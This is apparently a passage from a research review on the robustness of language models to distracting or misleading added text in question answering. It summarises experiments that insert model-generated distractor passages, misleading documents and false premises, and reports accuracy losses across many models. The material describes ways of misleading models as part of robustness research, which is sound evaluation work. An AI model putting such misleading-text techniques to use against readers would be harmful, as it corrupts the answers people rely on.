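"In-distribution" has a clear meaning for a model trained only on SQuAD, but a general model's training text is mostly unknown and may include SQuAD, other reading tests and the Wikipedia articles behind them. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) chose product reviews and medical cases to test Llama 2 and Mixtral on unfamiliar data. They explicitly assume that both kinds of text are out-of-distribution for these models.

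Most recent experiments avoid the problem by asking the same questions with and without the added text. The score without the added text is best called a clean score. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the added text, whatever the model was trained on. But the clean score doesn't measure how well a model does on data like its training data, so effective robustness measured against a line fitted to SQuAD-trained models would be hard to interpret.

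#### Memorized answers

AddSent has been public since 2017 and AdversarialQA since 2020. AddSent keeps SQuAD's questions and answers, so memorizing them can raise a model's AddSent score without improving its reading comprehension. This probably happened with XLNet-123++, the leaderboard model that had trained on those questions.

Meta tried to estimate how much contamination raised Llama 3's benchmark scores. Its researchers counted a test example as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occur in the training text. They compared the score on the whole dataset with the score on the uncontaminated part. For SQuAD, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no gain from contamination at any model size. For QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, it reports gains of 2.4 to 11.0 points, but 99 percent of the examples were contaminated, which left few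 for the comparison. The table of estimates doesn't include the adversarial tests.

#### Long answers

F1 was designed for systems that copy a span from the passage. A language model may answer in a full sentence, which lowers its precision even if the answer is right. Wu and colleagues therefore dropped F1 for conversational models and used inclusion match, which only checks whether the output contains an accepted answer. Others use a second language model to judge the answer. The table shows how three made-up replies score under these rules. The question is which city Tesla moved to, the correct answer is "Prague", and a distractor mentions Chicago.

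| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Inclusion match | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prague" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880" | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| "Chicago, not Prague" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

F1 scores the wrong reply higher than the correct sentence. Inclusion match marks all three replies as correct, which is a particular problem with distractors because a misled model may mention both candidate answers. A judge can handle all three replies but also makes mistakes.

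The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks fragile. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers with both F1 and a judge. Without added documents, grok-4.3 got 39.5 F1 and gpt-5-mini got 66.6, but their judged accuracy was 74.4 and 76.3 percent. Grok-4.3's answers averaged 254 characters and gpt-5-mini's averaged 34. With four misleading documents added, grok-4.3 lost a quarter of its F1 but only 8 percent of its judged accuracy.

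### Three experiments with added documents

#### One misleading passage beside the right one

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting a passage is for a particular model. They gave the model a question and a passage that doesn't answer it, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contains no answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

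$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Some of the passages came from a search of Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. Some of these mention a wrong answer but place it in a hypothetical case, deny it or present it as uncertain, and the rest only discuss a related topic. The researchers used a separate model to remove passages that contained or implied the correct answer.

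One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". A generated passage says that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When this passage came after the correct one, Falcon-3-3B answered with that film.

The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions when models read the correct passage alone, with a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2), or with a hard distractor (an effect above 0.8). An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Scores with a distractor are averages over both orders of the two passages.

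| Model | Correct passage only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss with hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

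The passages that search systems fetched were among the most distracting. Adding a second model to rank the results more accurately made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage that a good search system ranks highly looks a lot like an answer. The seven models also tended to be distracted by the same passages, much as AddSent sentences chosen to mislead one 2017 system lowered the accuracy of the others.

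#### Whole documents on the same topic

Luo and colleagues tested longer texts, using 270 questions about 85 PDF documents such as reports and manuals. They added either two or four documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. For comparison, they added the same number of documents from other questions, so the two conditions had similar lengths and differed mainly in topic. With four added documents, the typical input grew from 35 pages to more than 120.

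The prompt told the models to use only the documents, to answer briefly, and to reply "Not answerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The judge, gpt-5.4-nano, compared each reply with the reference answer and counted refusals as wrong.

| Model | Source only | With four unrelated documents | With four on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
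| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The losses with same-topic documents are 5.6, 0.7 and 6.2 points. For gpt-5-mini, same-topic documents lowered the score significantly more than unrelated documents of similar length when the researchers pooled the two-document and four-document tests. The other two models show no clear difference. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the models.

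These documents are also less misleading than AddSent's distractors, because Luo's team chose them for their topic and they need not contain a sentence that looks like an answer to the question.

#### Text written to mislead

Lee and colleagues had a language model write a misleading text for each question in eleven datasets and tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two of the datasets, MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, contain questions that require combining facts from several passages. The table shows the models' scores on these two datasets, calculated with each dataset's own scoring rule.

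| Model | MuSiQue, clean | MuSiQue, misleading | MultihopRAG, clean | MultihopRAG, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 26.0 |

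Scores fall by 5 to 54 points, far more than in the other two experiments. Adding a random document lowers scores on MuSiQue by only 2 to 15 points, so longer input can't explain most of the loss.

The size of these losses is somewhat uncertain. Lee's team describes a filter that removed added text that helped answer the question, whereas Jia and Liang's checkers removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. If some of the generated texts contradict that answer, they might mislead a careful reader too. Some of the scores are also odd. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 41.0 on MultihopRAG with a random document but 63.3 with a misleading one. The paper lists Qwen3-30B's score on the misleading version of MuSiQue as 22.2 in one table and 46.5 in another, perhaps because the scores come from two versions of the model.

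### Whether the clean score predicted the loss

In the seven-model test by Amiraz and colleagues, the clean score accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy with a hard distractor (R² of 0.33, calculated from their table). Without Falcon-3-3B, the weakest model on both measures, R² is close to zero. The clean scores also span less than 6 points, which weakens any correlation.

The range is wider in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, but how well standard accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy depends on the dataset. R² is 0.59 on MuSiQue, 0.00 on MultihopRAG and 0.75 on SealQA, which tests questions with conflicting or unhelpful search results. Gemini-2.5-Pro has the highest clean score on all three. It loses about 50 points on MuSiQue and MultihopRAG but only 1.6 on SealQA, where gpt-oss-120b loses 22.8. Seven models are too few for a reliable R², but these reversals are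 too large to be explained by chance on a few questions.

The result is very different for ordinary edits to a passage. Wu and colleagues, who also used AdversarialQA, tested 22 conversational models on 234 SQuAD questions with edited passages that had caused errors in older models such as BERT. GPT-4o scored 93.2 percent on the original passages and 85.9 percent on the edited ones, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.6 to 73.9 percent. The clean score predicts the score on edited passages with an R² of 0.96 across all 22 models, and still 0.80 among the 16 with clean scores above 80 percent.

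This agreement arises partly because many edits leave the sentence containing the answer unchanged, so the question is nearly the same in both versions. Faulty questions may also account for some of the drop. In a related sample of edited passages that had misled the older models, people could still find the correct answer only 86 percent of the time.

Some tests put false information in the question rather than the passage. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that leading chatbots correctly answered more than 90 percent of well-formed questions about recent news. When the researchers added a false detail to each question, such as the wrong person or date, the gap between the best and worst chatbot grew from 8 to 51 points. Grok 4 came first and GPT-5 last both times, so scores on the well-formed questions predicted the best and worst chatbots but not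 the size of the gap between them.

### Size, training and longer reasoning

#### Size

Amiraz and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that larger models lose less accuracy. With a hard distractor, the three models with 3 billion parameters lose about 11 points each, those with 7 or 8 billion lose 9 on average, and the one with 70 billion loses 6. Clean accuracy hardly changes with size, so size predicts the loss better here. The distracting effect of the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* also falls with size, from 0.97 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.31 for the 8-billion one and 0.04 for the largest.

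The accuracy figures probably understate the advantage of size. A passage is classed as hard by its effect on a particular model, so the largest model was apparently tested on passages that had already distracted it. But the three Llamas are different releases, so they differ in training as well as size.

Other results don't follow size as neatly. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B loses about as much as Qwen3-4B, 53 points against 54. On edited SQuAD passages, Qwen2.5-7B loses 7 points, while the 3B and 14B versions lose 10 to 11. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests six models on false premises about health, finance and law rather than on reading, also found that performance didn't rise steadily with size.

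#### Training

Training can greatly change how much accuracy a model of a given size loses to misleading text. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on questions with added text, rewarding correct final answers. Its score with misleading text rose from 8.1 to 34.3 on MuSiQue and from 26.0 to 47.0 on MultihopRAG. When the added text was a random document instead, its score rose 7 points on MuSiQue and fell 5 on MultihopRAG, so most of the improvement was specific to misleading text. The same training did little for Qwen3-4B, whose score with misleading text went from 17.5 to 22.4 on MuSiQue and from 29.0 to 28.0 on MultihopRAG.

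Training can raise a model's score without improving its reading. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages, and compared training on the most distracting passages with training on ordinary search results. The table shows accuracy on new Natural Questions examples, split by whether any of the passages contained the answer.

| Model and training passages | Answer in a passage | Answer in no passage |
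|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary search results | 57.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hard distractors | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary search results | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 |

All of the gain is on questions the passages don't answer, where the model has to answer from memory. Both models did slightly worse on questions the passages do answer. They seem to have learned to rely less on the passages and more on memory. On three other datasets, the smaller model improved at finding answers in the passages by 1 to 4 points, but the larger one didn't.

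#### Longer reasoning

Most of Lee's seven models lost a lot of accuracy even though all of them reason before answering, which might be expected to help them notice that a sentence is about the wrong person. As the added text became more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning and got fewer answers right. Lee and colleagues describe this as extra computation making performance worse. But a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, in which case shortening the reasoning wouldn't help.

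*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning length by giving models different reasoning budgets. It tests simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added, so it is only a comparison for reading comprehension. Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so with just one distractor, and the Claude 4 models only with several. OpenAI's o-series models stayed accurate throughout, so longer reasoning isn't harmful in itself. How a model was trained to reason probably matters more than the length of its reasoning.

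Giving a model search and other tools is another way to increase computation. In Lee's experiments, this raised average scores across the eleven datasets on clean input but lowered them with every kind of added text. The researchers suggest that such systems rely on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

A different prompt, designed to make models find the relevant material in a long input before answering, helped a little. Lee's team tested it and concluded that prompting rarely improves robustness, but their averages over all eleven datasets are more mixed. The prompt raised the average in five of nine comparisons, including all three with misleading text, though four of the five gains were below 4 percent. On MuSiQue and MultihopRAG with misleading text, it raised five of six scores by 2 to 6 points. The sixth, for the distilled Llama model on MultihopRAG,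 fell by a point.
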